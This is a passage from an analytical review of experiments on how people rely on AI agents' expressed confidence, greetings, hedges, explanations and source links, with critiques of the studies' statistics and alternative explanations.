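In the experiment on confidence, 50 people met two agents that answered the same 30 geography questions. Both agents gave 20 answers with moderate markers. The confident agent gave its other ten with strong markers and the hesitant agent gave its other ten with weak ones. These are the results in the preprints:

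| | Confident agent | Hesitant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong markers | 95.2% | None used |
| Reliance on moderate markers (matched reliance) | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Reliance on weak markers | None used | 9.6% |
| Competence, from 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 2.45 |
| Would play another round with it | 74% | 39.8% |

The running text of both preprints gives the matched reliance rates as 49% and 54%. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but the gap between the agents is five points in both sets of figures.

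A difference of five percentage points over 20 statements is one extra answer accepted per player. The other two measures changed much more. Competence fell by 0.9 on a scale that spans four points, and the share of people who would play again fell by 34 percentage points. Most players said they would rather play alone than with the hesitant agent, although on average they had just relied on more than half of its moderately confident statements.

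The evidence for the five-point gap is weaker than the July preprint suggests. The preprint reports a t statistic of −62.25. A t statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance if the experiment were repeated. Fifty people judged 20 moderate statements from each agent, which gives about 1,000 decisions per agent. If those decisions were independent, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and a five-point difference would give a t statistic a little over 2 in size. The reported figure is probably so much larger because the researchers resampled their data 1,000 times (bootstrapping) and seem to have treated each resample as a new observation. With that method, resampling 10,000 times would have made the statistic even larger without adding any data beyond the same 50 people.

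A t statistic of about 2 is still some evidence that the gap is real. A better test would compare each player's two rates, as the within-subject design allows. That test could give stronger or weaker evidence than this rough calculation, depending on how consistently players favoured the hesitant agent.

The gap varied by phrase. Players relied on "I'm pretty sure it's..." 20% more often when it came from the hesitant agent, on "I think it's..." 18% more often, and on "It's likely it's..." 15% more often. These are the largest gaps in a set that averages five points. If each player saw each phrase once from each agent, a rise of 20 points would mean ten more people out of 50, and some phrases would show large changes by chance.

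Zhou and colleagues also found that the phrases with the lowest reliance for the confident agent tended to show the largest increases in reliance when the hesitant agent used them (a correlation of −0.38). This fits their expectation that ambiguous phrases would be the most sensitive to context. However, chance alone would produce part of the pattern. If reliance on a phrase happened to be unusually low with the confident agent, it would appear to rise with the hesitant agent just by returning to normal.

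### "I'm happy to help!"

The experiments on greetings varied the agents' friendliness but not their confidence. In the July 2024 preprint, 50 people played with three agents. One was named Agent37821 and another had a human name, Gordon. The third, again named Marvin, opened about half of its answers with "I'm happy to help!". Each agent gave five answers with strong markers, 20 with moderate ones and five with weak ones.

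| | Agent37821 | Gordon | Marvin, with greetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, from 1 to 5 | 2.53 | 2.68 | 3.46 |
| Competence, from 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 3.05 | 3.07 |
| Humanlikeness, from 1 to 5 | 2.48 | 2.66 | 2.90 |
| Would play another round with it | 46.6% | 47.6% | 52.3% |
| Reliance on strong markers | 86.4% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Reliance on moderate markers | 47.4% | 49.3% | 52.7% |
| Reliance on weak markers | 6.4% | 9.6% | 8.0% |

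The greeting clearly made Marvin seem warmer but hardly affected the other judgements. Marvin's competence rating was only 0.02 higher than Gordon's, and the difference in willingness to play again amounted to two or three people. Reliance on moderate markers was 3.4 points higher for Marvin than for Gordon. If that difference is real, it is unlikely to have come from a higher opinion of Marvin's competence, because players rated the two almost equally competent.

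Zhou and colleagues describe warmth as affecting how people see the whole agent, but their figures suggest that players relied more on the particular answers that came with a greeting and treated Marvin's other answers much like Gordon's. Players relied on Marvin's moderately confident answers 52.7% of the time overall, and 57.4% of the time when the answers began with the greeting. If exactly half of those answers had a greeting, the rate for the rest must have been about 48%, slightly below Gordon's 49.3%. The same calculation for strong markers gives 87% for Marvin's answers without a greeting, compared with 88% for Gordon's.

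Giving the agent a human name made little difference. The preprint, again using bootstrapping and a t-test, reports Gordon's 49.3% on moderate markers as significantly higher than Agent37821's 47.4%. But with about 1,000 decisions for each agent, chance could easily produce a two-point gap.

For the October 2024 preprint, the researchers tried five greetings instead of one. On average, a greeting raised reliance by 1.68 percentage points, or about half an extra answer accepted in a game of 30 questions.

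### What "30% more" compares

The best-known figure from the greeting experiments, 30%, comes from comparing the reliance of users who gave high competence ratings with that of users who gave low ones. The effect of adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" was much smaller, at 1.68 points. Most readers would take the 30% to be the effect of the greeting, because Zhou and colleagues write in the published paper's abstract that polite openings cause participants to see models as more competent and "in turn, rely 30% more on their generations".

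In a similar comparison in the July preprint, the researchers grouped players by how warm they had found the agents, and reliance rose from 35% to 64% as the warmth rating increased. Marvin's greeting raised the average warmth rating by less than one point on the scale, and most people who found an agent very warm probably differed in other ways from those who found it cold, so these results don't show that a greeting adds 29 points to reliance.

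The 30% would be an effect of greetings only if greetings led people who would otherwise have thought the agent incompetent to think it competent. In the July experiment, greetings changed the average competence rating by 0.02.

The October preprint supports the link between competence and reliance with a correlation of 0.96 across groups of users. A regression in its appendix, however, explained only 33% of the variance in reliance, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.57 if there were a single predictor. The two results are compatible because averaging over a group hides differences among its members.

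Suppose 100 people rate an agent's competence, with 20 people at each point on the scale. In every group, half the people rely on the agent more than the group's average and half rely on it less:

| Competence rating | Ten people rely | The other ten rely | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 40% | 80% | 60% |
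| 5 | 50% | 90% | 70% |

The groups' average reliance rises in a straight line with their rating, so the correlation between the two is 1. But the ratings explain only a third of the variance in reliance among the 100 people. Ten of the people who gave the agent the lowest rating relied on it half the time, as did ten of those who gave it the highest.

A high correlation across groups means that average reliance rises steadily with the rating, but a developer may still be unable to predict what one user will do from that user's rating. If the developer knows only that Nadia rated a chatbot 4 out of 5, her reliance could be either 40% or 80%, according to the table.

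Neither the 0.96 nor the 33% shows that thinking an agent competent causes people to rely on it. The researchers decided which agents used greetings, but not how competent each player thought an agent was. Some people believe machines more readily than others do, and they would both rely on an agent more and rate it higher, even if the rating had no influence on their choices. Reliance could also affect ratings, because players who have accepted most of an agent's answers may decide afterwards that it must have been good rather than admit they chose badly.

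The confidence experiment gives another reason for caution. Making the agent hesitant lowered its competence ratings far more than any greeting raised them. Yet players relied slightly more on the hesitant agent's moderate statements, which suggests that a lower opinion of an agent's competence doesn't always reduce reliance.

### Five subjects

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the subject of a question affects reliance. Fifty people played with five agents, each of which handled one subject. The questions came from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a collection of exam questions that researchers use to test language models. Each agent gave four answers with strong markers, ten with moderate ones and four with weak ones. The reliance rates were the same in the July 2024 preprint and the published paper:

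| Subject | Strong markers | Moderate markers | Weak markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1% | 58.5% | 14.6% |
| Abstract algebra | 87.0% | 59.8% | 12.0% |
| Philosophy | 89.1% | 52.7% | 6.2% |
| World religion | 83.9% | 51.0% | 6.8% |
| Law | 83.3% | 49.6% | 7.3% |

After moderate markers, players relied on the two mathematical agents about eight points more than on the other three. After weak markers, they relied on the mathematical agents about twice as often as on the others, though still rarely. The pattern was less clear after strong markers, where players relied on the philosophy agent slightly more than on the algebra agent. The abstract of the published paper gives a difference of 10% for questions involving calculation. The largest gap in the table is 10.2 points, between algebra and law after moderate markers.

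Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think of AI agents as machines that are good at calculation. They note the irony that a language model produces the answer to a sum the same way it produces any other text.

The mathematics questions may also have been harder to look up. One of the algebra questions asks for the remainder on dividing 3^47 by 23, and one of the religion questions asks what *ajiva* means in Jain tradition. Most people could find the meaning of *ajiva* with a quick search, but many would have to learn some number theory to check the remainder. Saying "I'll look it up" had the same payoff in the game for both questions, but players may have imagined actually doing it. If so, they could have relied more on the mathematical agents because looking up the answer seemed harder, even if they thought those agents were no better.

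A pilot experiment with different subjects gave a less clear result. Reliance on moderate markers was 58.0% for accounting, 56.2% for clinical knowledge, 55.6% for psychology, and 51.8% for both general trivia and law. Zhou and colleagues say accounting and clinical knowledge involved more calculation, since the clinical questions included drug doses. But calculation can't explain why players relied on the psychology agent almost as much as on the clinical one after moderate markers, and more after strong and weak ones.

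### An audit with simulated players

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) looked again at the subject experiment to find out whether language models could play the game in place of people. If they could, developers would be able to test a new chatbot without recruiting anyone. To judge the models, they first had to work out how precise the human results were.

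Five subjects make ten pairs, so three classes of marker give 30 comparisons. Zhou and colleagues published the 15 reliance rates but not the individual choices behind them. Wang and Hu therefore assumed that every choice was independent and that each published rate was the true probability of relying. They calculated how much each difference could vary by chance with 50 players. Only eight of the 30 differences were clearly distinguishable from zero.

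All eight differences are between a mathematical subject and a non-mathematical one. Five involve moderate markers, three involve weak ones, and none involves strong ones. Players relied on the mathematics agent's confident answers 6.8 points more than on the law agent's, but the range of plausible values ran from zero to 13.5. The results therefore support a general difference between mathematical and other subjects, but not finer distinctions, such as greater reliance on a philosophy agent than on a law agent.

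The count of eight differences depends on the statistical model. One person's choices are unlikely to be independent, because some players rely on everything and others on very little. Wang and Hu found that 14 differences stood out when they used a different approximation and assumed a moderate correlation among each person's choices. The count can be higher because correlation can make within-subject comparisons more precise. Without data on the individual choices, nobody outside the original team can tell which count is closer to the truth.

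Language models simulated the human players poorly. Wang and Hu gave several freely available models the 90 questions from the subject experiment, each with an agent's unfinished answer, and had them choose between relying on the agent and looking up the answer. The most accurate model, Mistral Small, had reliance rates that differed from the human ones by 22.5 percentage points on average. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new human players would give a difference of only about 2.5 points. After a strong marker on a mathematics question, people relied on the agent 90.1% of the time, while Mistral Small did so 43.2% of the time. The smallest model chose to look up every answer.

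Mistral Small also poorly predicted how people's reliance differs between subjects. Its errors on these differences averaged 8.3 points, whereas assuming no difference would have given an average error of 4.6 points. Accurate predictions of the differences could have made the simulation useful even though it got the overall level wrong.

These results apply to the models and instructions that Wang and Hu tried. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and they did not test any leading commercial systems. They acknowledge substantial help from AI research agents with the experiments and the writing.

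In the original game, the algebra agent answered only algebra questions and the law agent only law questions, so players may have been responding to the agent's specialty or to the questions themselves. In the audit, Wang and Hu separated the two by giving each question to every agent in turn, so a question about Jainism could come with an answer from the law agent. After strong markers, Mistral Small's reliance was 13.3 points higher on average when the agent's specialty matched the question. A model's reaction is poor evidence of how people would react, but the same design with human players could show whether people rely on a mathematics agent because they think it is good at mathematics or because the questions are hard to check.

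## Why people can rely on an agent they rate as less competent

In the confidence experiment, players rated the hesitant agent less competent and mostly declined another round with it, but they accepted more of its moderately confident answers. Measuring reliance over the same answers that the ratings cover removes part of this discrepancy.

### Pooled and matched reliance

Zhou and colleagues report a reliance rate for each kind of answer but no rate for each agent as a whole. That pooled rate follows from their published figures and from each agent's mix of 20 moderate answers and ten strong or weak ones:

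confident agent = (10 × 95.2% + 20 × 52.4%) ÷ 30 = 66.7%

hesitant agent = (20 × 57.4% + 10 × 9.6%) ÷ 30 = 41.5%

The average player therefore accepted about 20 of the confident agent's answers and 12 of the hesitant agent's. The matched rates in the preprints' running text are slightly lower and would make the pooled rates 64.4% and 39.2%, but the gap is 25 points either way.

Pooled reliance, the competence ratings and the decision about another round all favour the confident agent by a wide margin. Only matched reliance favours the hesitant one. This can easily happen because matched reliance, unlike the ratings and the decision, leaves out the ten answers on which the agents differed most.

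Those ten answers alone would put the confident agent 28.5 points ahead, and the 20 moderate answers reduce that lead by 3.3 points. At the published reliance rates for each kind of phrase, the hesitant agent would lead overall only if at least 29 of each agent's 30 answers were moderate. That is unrealistic, because two agents that differed in one answer out of 30 would sound almost the same, and players would have little reason to treat their moderate answers differently.

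The reversal resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. A hospital can cure a larger share of both its mild and its severe cases than another hospital does, yet have a lower overall cure rate because it treats a much larger proportion of severe cases. The total in the trivia game also depends heavily on the mix of cases.

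Both hospitals treat both kinds of patient, so a statistician can compare them on each kind and then correct the total for the mix. The two agents, however, shared only one kind of answer. The hesitant agent never used a strong marker and the confident agent never used a weak one, so we can't tell which agent players would have relied on more for those phrases. Zhou and colleagues also changed the mix on purpose, so correcting for it would remove the difference they wanted to study.

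Arithmetic also cannot explain the matched result. If players had treated "I'm pretty sure it's..." the same way from both agents, pooled reliance would still have differed by 28.5 points, but the matched gap would have been zero. The published matched gap is five points. If that gap is real, something about the rest of an agent's answers changed how players responded to the same phrase.

### Learning how a speaker uses words

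Zhou and colleagues connect the matched result to research on how listeners get used to a speaker's choice of words. Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you're probably going to say*, showed people scenes where a child asks for a blue or an orange gumball. The child can't see into the gumball machine, but an adult can, and tells her she "might" or will "probably" get one.

In one experiment, 80 people each watched either a cautious or a confident speaker talk about a gumball machine that the participants could also see. The cautious speaker used "might" when 60% of the gumballs were the right colour and "probably" when 90% were. The confident speaker used "might" at 25% and "probably" at 60%. Participants then heard the phrases again without seeing the machine, and spread ten coins over nine possible machines to show which one they thought the speaker had seen. Those who had watched the cautious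 speaker took both "might" and "probably" to mean a higher chance than those who had watched the confident speaker did.

In the gumball experiment, as in the trivia one, people gave more weight to a middling phrase when it came from the more cautious speaker. But they had different information to learn from in the two experiments. Gumball participants saw the true chance next to each phrase and heard "might" and "probably" equally often from both speakers. Trivia players never found out whether an answer was right, so they could learn only which phrases an agent used and how often.

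A speaker's reluctance to use strong phrases may change what their weaker phrases mean. Schuster and Degen describe two imaginary speakers who both count "probably" as true above 75% and "almost certainly" as true above 95%, but one of them dislikes saying "almost certainly". When the other speaker says "probably", it suggests a chance between 75% and 95%, because above that they would have used the stronger phrase. When the reluctant speaker says it, it could mean anything from 75% to 100%. Similarly, the hesitant trivia agent never used a strong marker, so a player might reasonably have taken "I'm pretty sure" as the most confident thing it would ever say, even though the same phrase was the least confident one the confident agent used.

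Another of their experiments supports this reading, because it found that the available alternatives changed how people expected a speaker to use a phrase. They showed 420 people the contents of different machines and asked how likely an adult would be to use each of two phrases for each machine. The participants had not watched a particular speaker beforehand. They thought "might" suited a wider range of chances when the other option was "You'll get a blue one" than when it was "You'll probably get a blue one".

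Schuster and Degen also compared computer models of what the listeners in the coin experiment had learned. A model in which listeners learned nothing about the speaker accounted for 66% of the variation in the average ratings. This rose to 88.5% when the modeled listeners learned only which phrases the speaker preferred, 88.8% when they learned only what the speaker meant by them, and 92.7% when they learned both. Trivia players could learn directly which phrases an agent preferred, but could only guess what it meant by them.

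*Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions* reanalyzed data from Schuster and Degen and found that listeners vary in how much they adapt to a speaker. The five-point average in the trivia game could therefore come from a few players who adjusted a lot and many who didn't adjust.

### Two equally accurate agents

To see how much this explanation can account for, suppose two agents are equally accurate, and each one's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Both say "I'm pretty sure" for two-thirds of their answers. The confident agent says "I'm certain" for the one-third of its answers most likely to be right, while the hesitant agent says "I'm not sure" for the one-third least likely to be right. Each agent then uses these phrases in the same proportions as its counterpart in the trivia game.

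The confident agent says "I'm pretty sure" when its chance of being right is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, which averages 1/3. The hesitant agent says it when its chance is anywhere from 1/3 to 1, which averages 2/3. Someone who understood both agents perfectly would accept the phrase from the hesitant agent and reject it from the confident one. This predicts the direction of the matched result.

It doesn't correctly predict pooled reliance, though. Under the game's scoring, the ideal player would accept 33% of the confident agent's answers (only the "certain" ones) and 67% of the hesitant agent's. The published rates imply 67% for the confident agent and 41% for the hesitant one. Players who relied on answers in proportion to their chance of being right, instead of switching from rejecting to accepting at a 50% chance, would accept 50% of each agent's answers, which doesn't match the published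 rates either.

Far more players wanted another round with the confident agent, although the ideal player would also have no reason to prefer either one. Ten "certain" answers with a 5/6 chance of being right are worth 6.7 points on average, the same as 20 "pretty sure" answers with a 2/3 chance.

Players seem to have taken confidence partly as a sign of ability, which is sensible when nobody reveals the answers. An agent that often sounds certain about obscure capitals may know more capitals, or may simply talk that way, and the player can't tell which. This problem didn't arise in the gumball experiments because both speakers could see the machine. Listeners could learn about a speaker's habits and the gumballs from a cautious phrase, but they had little reason to think the speaker was ignorant.

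A listener who is unsure whether the agents differ in ability or in how they use words can combine the two beliefs. The table below shows the chances of being right that a listener would assign. The second belief is that both agents use "I'm not sure" for chances under 1/3, "I'm pretty sure" for chances from 1/3 to 2/3, and "I'm certain" for chances above 2/3, so the confident agent really does know more.

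| What the listener believes | "Pretty sure" from the confident agent | "Pretty sure" from the hesitant agent | All the confident agent's answers | All the hesitant agent's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ability, different use of words | 33% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Same use of words, different ability | 50% | 50% | 61% | 39% |
| 15% weight on the first belief, 85% on the second | 47.5% | 52.5% | 59% | 41% |

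The 15% in the last row is calculated backwards from a five-point gap, so it is not an estimate of what players believed. But the row shows that players need not be inconsistent to produce the trivia results. The same player can think that the hesitant agent is worse overall and that its "I'm pretty sure" is more likely to be right.

Listeners may also have a social reason to treat hesitation as a habit. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, notes that people hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status such as a manager, and that they may intuitively assume language models have similar motives. A player who thought the hesitant agent was only being modest would raise their estimate for all its markers. Players showed no sign of doing this with the weak markers, which they relied on 9.6% of the time, about as often as other players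 relied on weak markers from agents that used all three kinds.

If players interpret a phrase in light of an agent's other phrases, reliance on moderate markers from an agent that uses all three kinds should fall between the rates for the hesitant and confident agents. In the greeting experiment, the two agents without greetings had rates of 47.4% and 49.3%, which are below both. This comparison across experiments is rough because different people took part, so the explanation could still be right. But the results show that two groups of 50 players can differ by as much as the effect in question. Researchers could compare the rates within the same players by adding an agent with all three kinds of marker to the confidence experiment.

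### Accepting an answer and choosing a partner

Accepting an answer and choosing an agent for another round also require different amounts of confidence. Suppose a person gains *g* by relying on a right answer and loses *l* by relying on a wrong one, while not relying gains and loses nothing. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, relying pays when:

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, or *p* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

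In the trivia game, the gain and the loss were both one point, so the threshold was one half. The threshold is higher when a mistake does more harm. If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as the right dose does good, the threshold is 9/10. For a film's running time, where an error hardly matters, it might be 1/5. The threshold depends on the question and not on the agent, so it can't explain why players treated the same phrase differently. But it can explain why someone who accepts many of an agent's answers still declines to work with it again.

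When people decided whether to work with the agent for another round, the alternative was answering alone. How attractive that is depends on what a person already knows and how much they mind the effort. Neither factor matters when the only choice is between accepting an answer and looking it up for no points.

An imaginary player, Greta, thinks the hesitant agent's "pretty sure" answers are right 60% of the time, so each is worth 0.2 points on average and all 20 are worth 4. She looks up its ten weak answers for no points. She thinks the confident agent's "certain" answers are right 95% of the time and its "pretty sure" ones 55% of the time, which makes them worth 9 and 2 points, or 11 in total. If she played alone under the same scoring and entered her own answers, she would be 90% sure of eight capitals, worth 6.4 points, and would look up the rest.

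| | Confident agent | Hesitant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that "pretty sure" is right, in Greta's view | 55% | 60% |
| Average chance over all 30 answers | 68% | 45% |
| Answers she accepts | 30 | 20 |
| Points she expects with the agent | 11 | 4 |
| Points she expects alone | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Another round? | Yes | No |

Greta accepts two thirds of the hesitant agent's answers but then prefers to play without it. A reliance rate measures how many answers meet her threshold for accepting them, but not how far they exceed it. Twenty answers that are only slightly better than nothing are worth less to her than eight she knows herself.

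Few players would have known eight obscure capitals, and many may have imagined working alone with a search engine. Suppose a search always finds the answer and earns the point, but takes effort equivalent to 0.3 points. Greta then nets 0.7 points per question without an agent, so relying on one is better only if its answer has more than an 85% chance of being right. None of the hesitant agent's answers reaches that level. The confident agent's ten "certain" answers do, and each leaves her 0.2 points better off than searching, so she still chooses the confident agent and declines the hesitant one.

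If Greta disliked searching enough to count the effort as 0.9 points, her threshold would fall to 55%. The hesitant agent's "pretty sure" answers would then be worth relying on, and she would agree to another round without thinking any better of the agent. Some of the 39.8% of players who chose the hesitant agent may have disliked searching more than the other players did.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

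The players met both agents in one sitting, and the contrast may have exaggerated the gaps in perceived competence and willingness to work again. Contrast explains the matched result less well, because someone who thinks worse of the hesitant agent by comparison should, if anything, also doubt its "I'm pretty sure."

Researchers could test this by giving each person only one agent. If contrast between the agents produced the gap in ratings, that gap should shrink. If the matched gap comes from learning how each agent uses words, it should grow, because meeting two different speakers seems to weaken that learning. In Schuster and Degen's *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*, people who watched both a cautious and a confident speaker talk about gumballs formed different expectations of each, but the difference was only 0.49 standard deviations, compared with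 1.26 in an earlier experiment with one speaker per person.

Some of the shortfall came from people's answers about the first speaker affecting their answers about the second. Using only the answers about whichever speaker came first in the test, the difference was 0.72. Schuster and Degen suggest that people also keep track of how everyone in the session talks, which pulls their expectations towards an average speaker. In a version where both speakers used the phrases in the same way, the effect rose to 1.68. (That version existed only because of a scripting error, as they openly report.)

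Zhou and colleagues could run a small version of the one-agent test with the data they already have. Because the agents came in random order, about half the players met each agent first, and their choices before meeting the second can't reflect a contrast between the two. But about 25 players per agent is too few to detect a small effect. If players' matched rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, a new experiment would need about 390 players per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap. Detecting the gap in ratings would take far fewer players because that gap was much larger.

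The lack of feedback is another possible cause. Players had no way to learn that a hesitant agent was accurate or that a confident one was bluffing, so their competence ratings could reflect only how the agents talked. To test this, researchers could make the agents equally accurate overall and tell a random half of the players after each round whether the answer was right. If the low rating came from missing information, it should rise towards the confident agent's among players who got feedback, and stay low among the others. (Several experiments do give feedback, though with other agents and tasks.)

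Researchers could also use feedback to test whether the matched gap depends on beliefs about accuracy. In a separate version, they could make answers given with "I'm pretty sure" right exactly half the time for both agents. If the gap came from players' guesses about what each agent meant by the phrase, it should fade as they learned the true rate. If it persisted, the phrase may sound weaker after a run of "I'm certain".

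A simpler change would be to tell players at the start that both agents get the same number of questions right. Players could then no longer treat confidence as a sign of ability, so the gaps in competence ratings and pooled reliance should shrink. The matched gap should grow, because the only remaining explanation for the agents' different phrases is that they use words differently. If all three gaps stayed the same, players would probably be responding to the sound of the phrases rather than reasoning about the agents.

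The single competence rating at the end may also not reflect what players thought about particular answers. A player who gives the hesitant agent 2 out of 5 may be thinking mainly of its ten weak answers, its most distinctive feature. Researchers could check by asking players, as they see each answer, how likely it is to be right. If players thought the hesitant agent's moderate answers were more likely to be right than the confident agent's, their choices would match their beliefs about each answer. The conflict would come only from comparing a rating of the whole agent with behaviour on some of its answers.

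If players instead estimated that those answers were no more likely to be right when they came from the hesitant agent, they must have had another reason for accepting them. That reason may have been the scoring. Players could earn points only by relying on an agent, and the confident agent's strong answers gave them ten good opportunities. The hesitant agent never sounded more certain than "I'm pretty sure", so players who wanted a positive score may have settled for that. Estimating a chance for every answer could make people choose more carefully, so half the players should play without the extra question.

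## Experiments in which people see the answer and can check it

Trivia players had to choose without seeing the answer. People who ask a chatbot a question normally see the whole response, including any reasons or links, and can check it elsewhere. This gives ratings and reliance another reason to differ, since someone may rate a response as very useful but not rely on its answer because a link in it showed that the answer was wrong.

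### Hedged answers to medical questions

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes/no medical questions that few could answer from memory (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). Of the 404, 290 saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A", and the other 114 worked without it. Everyone could use the internet or any other source. The system's answers were lightly edited from ones Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. Four were right and four were wrong.

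Of the three groups with access to the system, one saw only plain answers. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or from a general perspective ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so people could not use a hedge to judge whether an answer was wrong.

People did not give an answer of their own first, so the researchers measured reliance by agreement with the system. The group without the system shows how often people would have reached the same answers anyway. These are the estimated averages:

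| | Plain answers | First-person hedges on half | General hedges on half | No system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in its answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | Not asked |
| Trust beliefs, from 1 to 5 | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | Not asked |
| Desire to use it, from 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | Not asked |
| Right final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

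First-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the system's answers and their confidence in them, and people got more questions right. General hedges shifted all three measures in the same directions as first-person hedges did, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Seeing answers without hedges raised agreement by 22.5 points compared with working without the system, and first-person hedges removed about a quarter of that increase.

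Trust beliefs about the system as a whole, which cover its ability, benevolence and integrity, hardly differed between groups, but people who saw first-person hedges had less desire to use the system. The beliefs score averages ratings of six statements, so opposite changes may have cancelled out. People may also find a system trustworthy but tiresome if they feel they have to check half of its answers.

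General hedges did not reduce people's desire to use the system, perhaps because few people attributed them to the system's own limitations. The share who did was 7.4% among people who saw general hedges, compared with 20.7% among those who saw first-person hedges. People who saw general hedges more often thought that the question was hard or the evidence was poor, and neither would be a reason to switch to another search engine.

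All three groups also saw some plain answers, which allows a rough comparison of matched reliance. Agreement with these plain answers was 79.5% when the other answers had first-person hedges, 84.7% when they had general hedges, and 80.9% when the system never hedged. In the trivia game, people relied more on a moderately confident phrase when it came from an agent that was otherwise hesitant. The medical results neither confirm nor contradict this, because the estimates come from separate statistical models and have standard errors of five to seven points.

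When hedged answers are compared with plain ones within each group, which hedge reduces reliance more depends on the measure. The first-person hedge lowered confidence in an answer by 0.44 points and the general hedge by 0.30. But agreement fell by 13.8 points with the general hedge and by 6.1 points with the first-person one, and the smaller drop could be due to chance.

The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the answers came from a 2023 search engine and the researchers deliberately chose a set in which half were wrong. The accuracy gain depends especially on that choice. People did better without the system than with its plain answers, so almost anything that led them to look elsewhere was likely to help.

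### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, then looked at what else in a response affects reliance. They had 308 people answer eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, people saw one response from an imaginary language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

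The experiment was within-subject, so each person saw all four kinds of response with both right and wrong answers. After each question, people rated how well the response justified its answer and how much it helped them decide on their own. They also rated their confidence in their final answer and could write a follow-up question for Theta.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
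|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When Theta was right** | | | | |
| Agreement | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Quality of justification, from 1 to 7 | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Help in deciding, from 1 to 7 | 2.56 | 5.14 | 4.90 | 6.13 |
| Confidence in own final answer, from 1 to 7 | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Wrote a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| **When Theta was wrong** | | | | |
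| Agreement | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Quality of justification, from 1 to 7 | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Help in deciding, from 1 to 7 | 2.91 | 5.32 | 4.59 | 5.62 |
| Confidence in own final answer, from 1 to 7 | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Wrote a follow-up question | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

Explanations raised both ratings and reliance. When Theta was right, an explanation increased agreement by 11 points and more than doubled the justification score. When Theta was wrong, an explanation raised the justification score by almost as much, and it increased agreement by 4.6 points without sources and 8.7 points with them.

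Without sources, people rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52), so the rating is a poor way to detect wrong answers. A developer who used it to choose between versions of a chatbot would add explanations without finding out that the explanations also made the chatbot's mistakes more convincing.

Participants agreed more with bare answers that were wrong than with those that were right, because of the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was usually the one people would have guessed. Participants who rejected Theta's right answer may have trusted their own mistaken guess.

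### Sources that help people disagree

Adding source links to a bare wrong answer lowered agreement with it from 78.2% to 68.2%, yet people rated the response as better justified and much more helpful. They also became more confident in their own final answers.

A high rating for help in deciding or for confidence is compatible with rejecting Theta's answer. The question about help in deciding asked whether the response included information that helped people work out their final answer, and a link to a page that contradicts Theta does that. The confidence rating is about people's own answer, not Theta's, so those who reject Theta's answer after reading such a page have good reason to feel confident.

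In their comments, 45 people wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when its sources contradicted it. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still got the question right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Clicking may not have caused the whole difference, since careful people may be more likely both to click and to doubt a wrong answer.

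The links were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from the AI search engine Perplexity and found them all real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants said that just seeing sources made an answer more believable, so links to irrelevant or invented pages could increase overreliance among the many people who never open them.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the response to the Brazil question was "yes", but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so Brazil has roughly half. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. The contradictory explanations also got lower justification ratings, but only slightly (5.13 compared with 5.59).

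Ratings and reliance both fell, but by very different amounts. The contradictory explanations still scored far higher for justification than wrong answers with no explanation, which averaged about 3.4 with or without sources. Agreement with these unexplained wrong answers averaged 73.2%, slightly more than with the contradictory explanations. A given difference in ratings therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in reliance.

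The contradictions arose by accident in the explanations for three questions, so people may have found those answers easier to doubt for other reasons. A fairer test would compare copies of the same explanation with and without an added contradiction.

Kim and colleagues' results show how ratings of one response compare with reliance on that response. The researchers did not ask what people thought of Theta in general, so the results do not show whether anyone would want to use Theta again.

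### Lower trust with no clear change in behaviour

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) gave people much more detailed help with checking. The system splits a chatbot's answer about research papers into separate claims, matches each claim to evidence in the papers, and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. The researchers compared it with an ordinary interface that linked sentences in the answer to passages in the papers.

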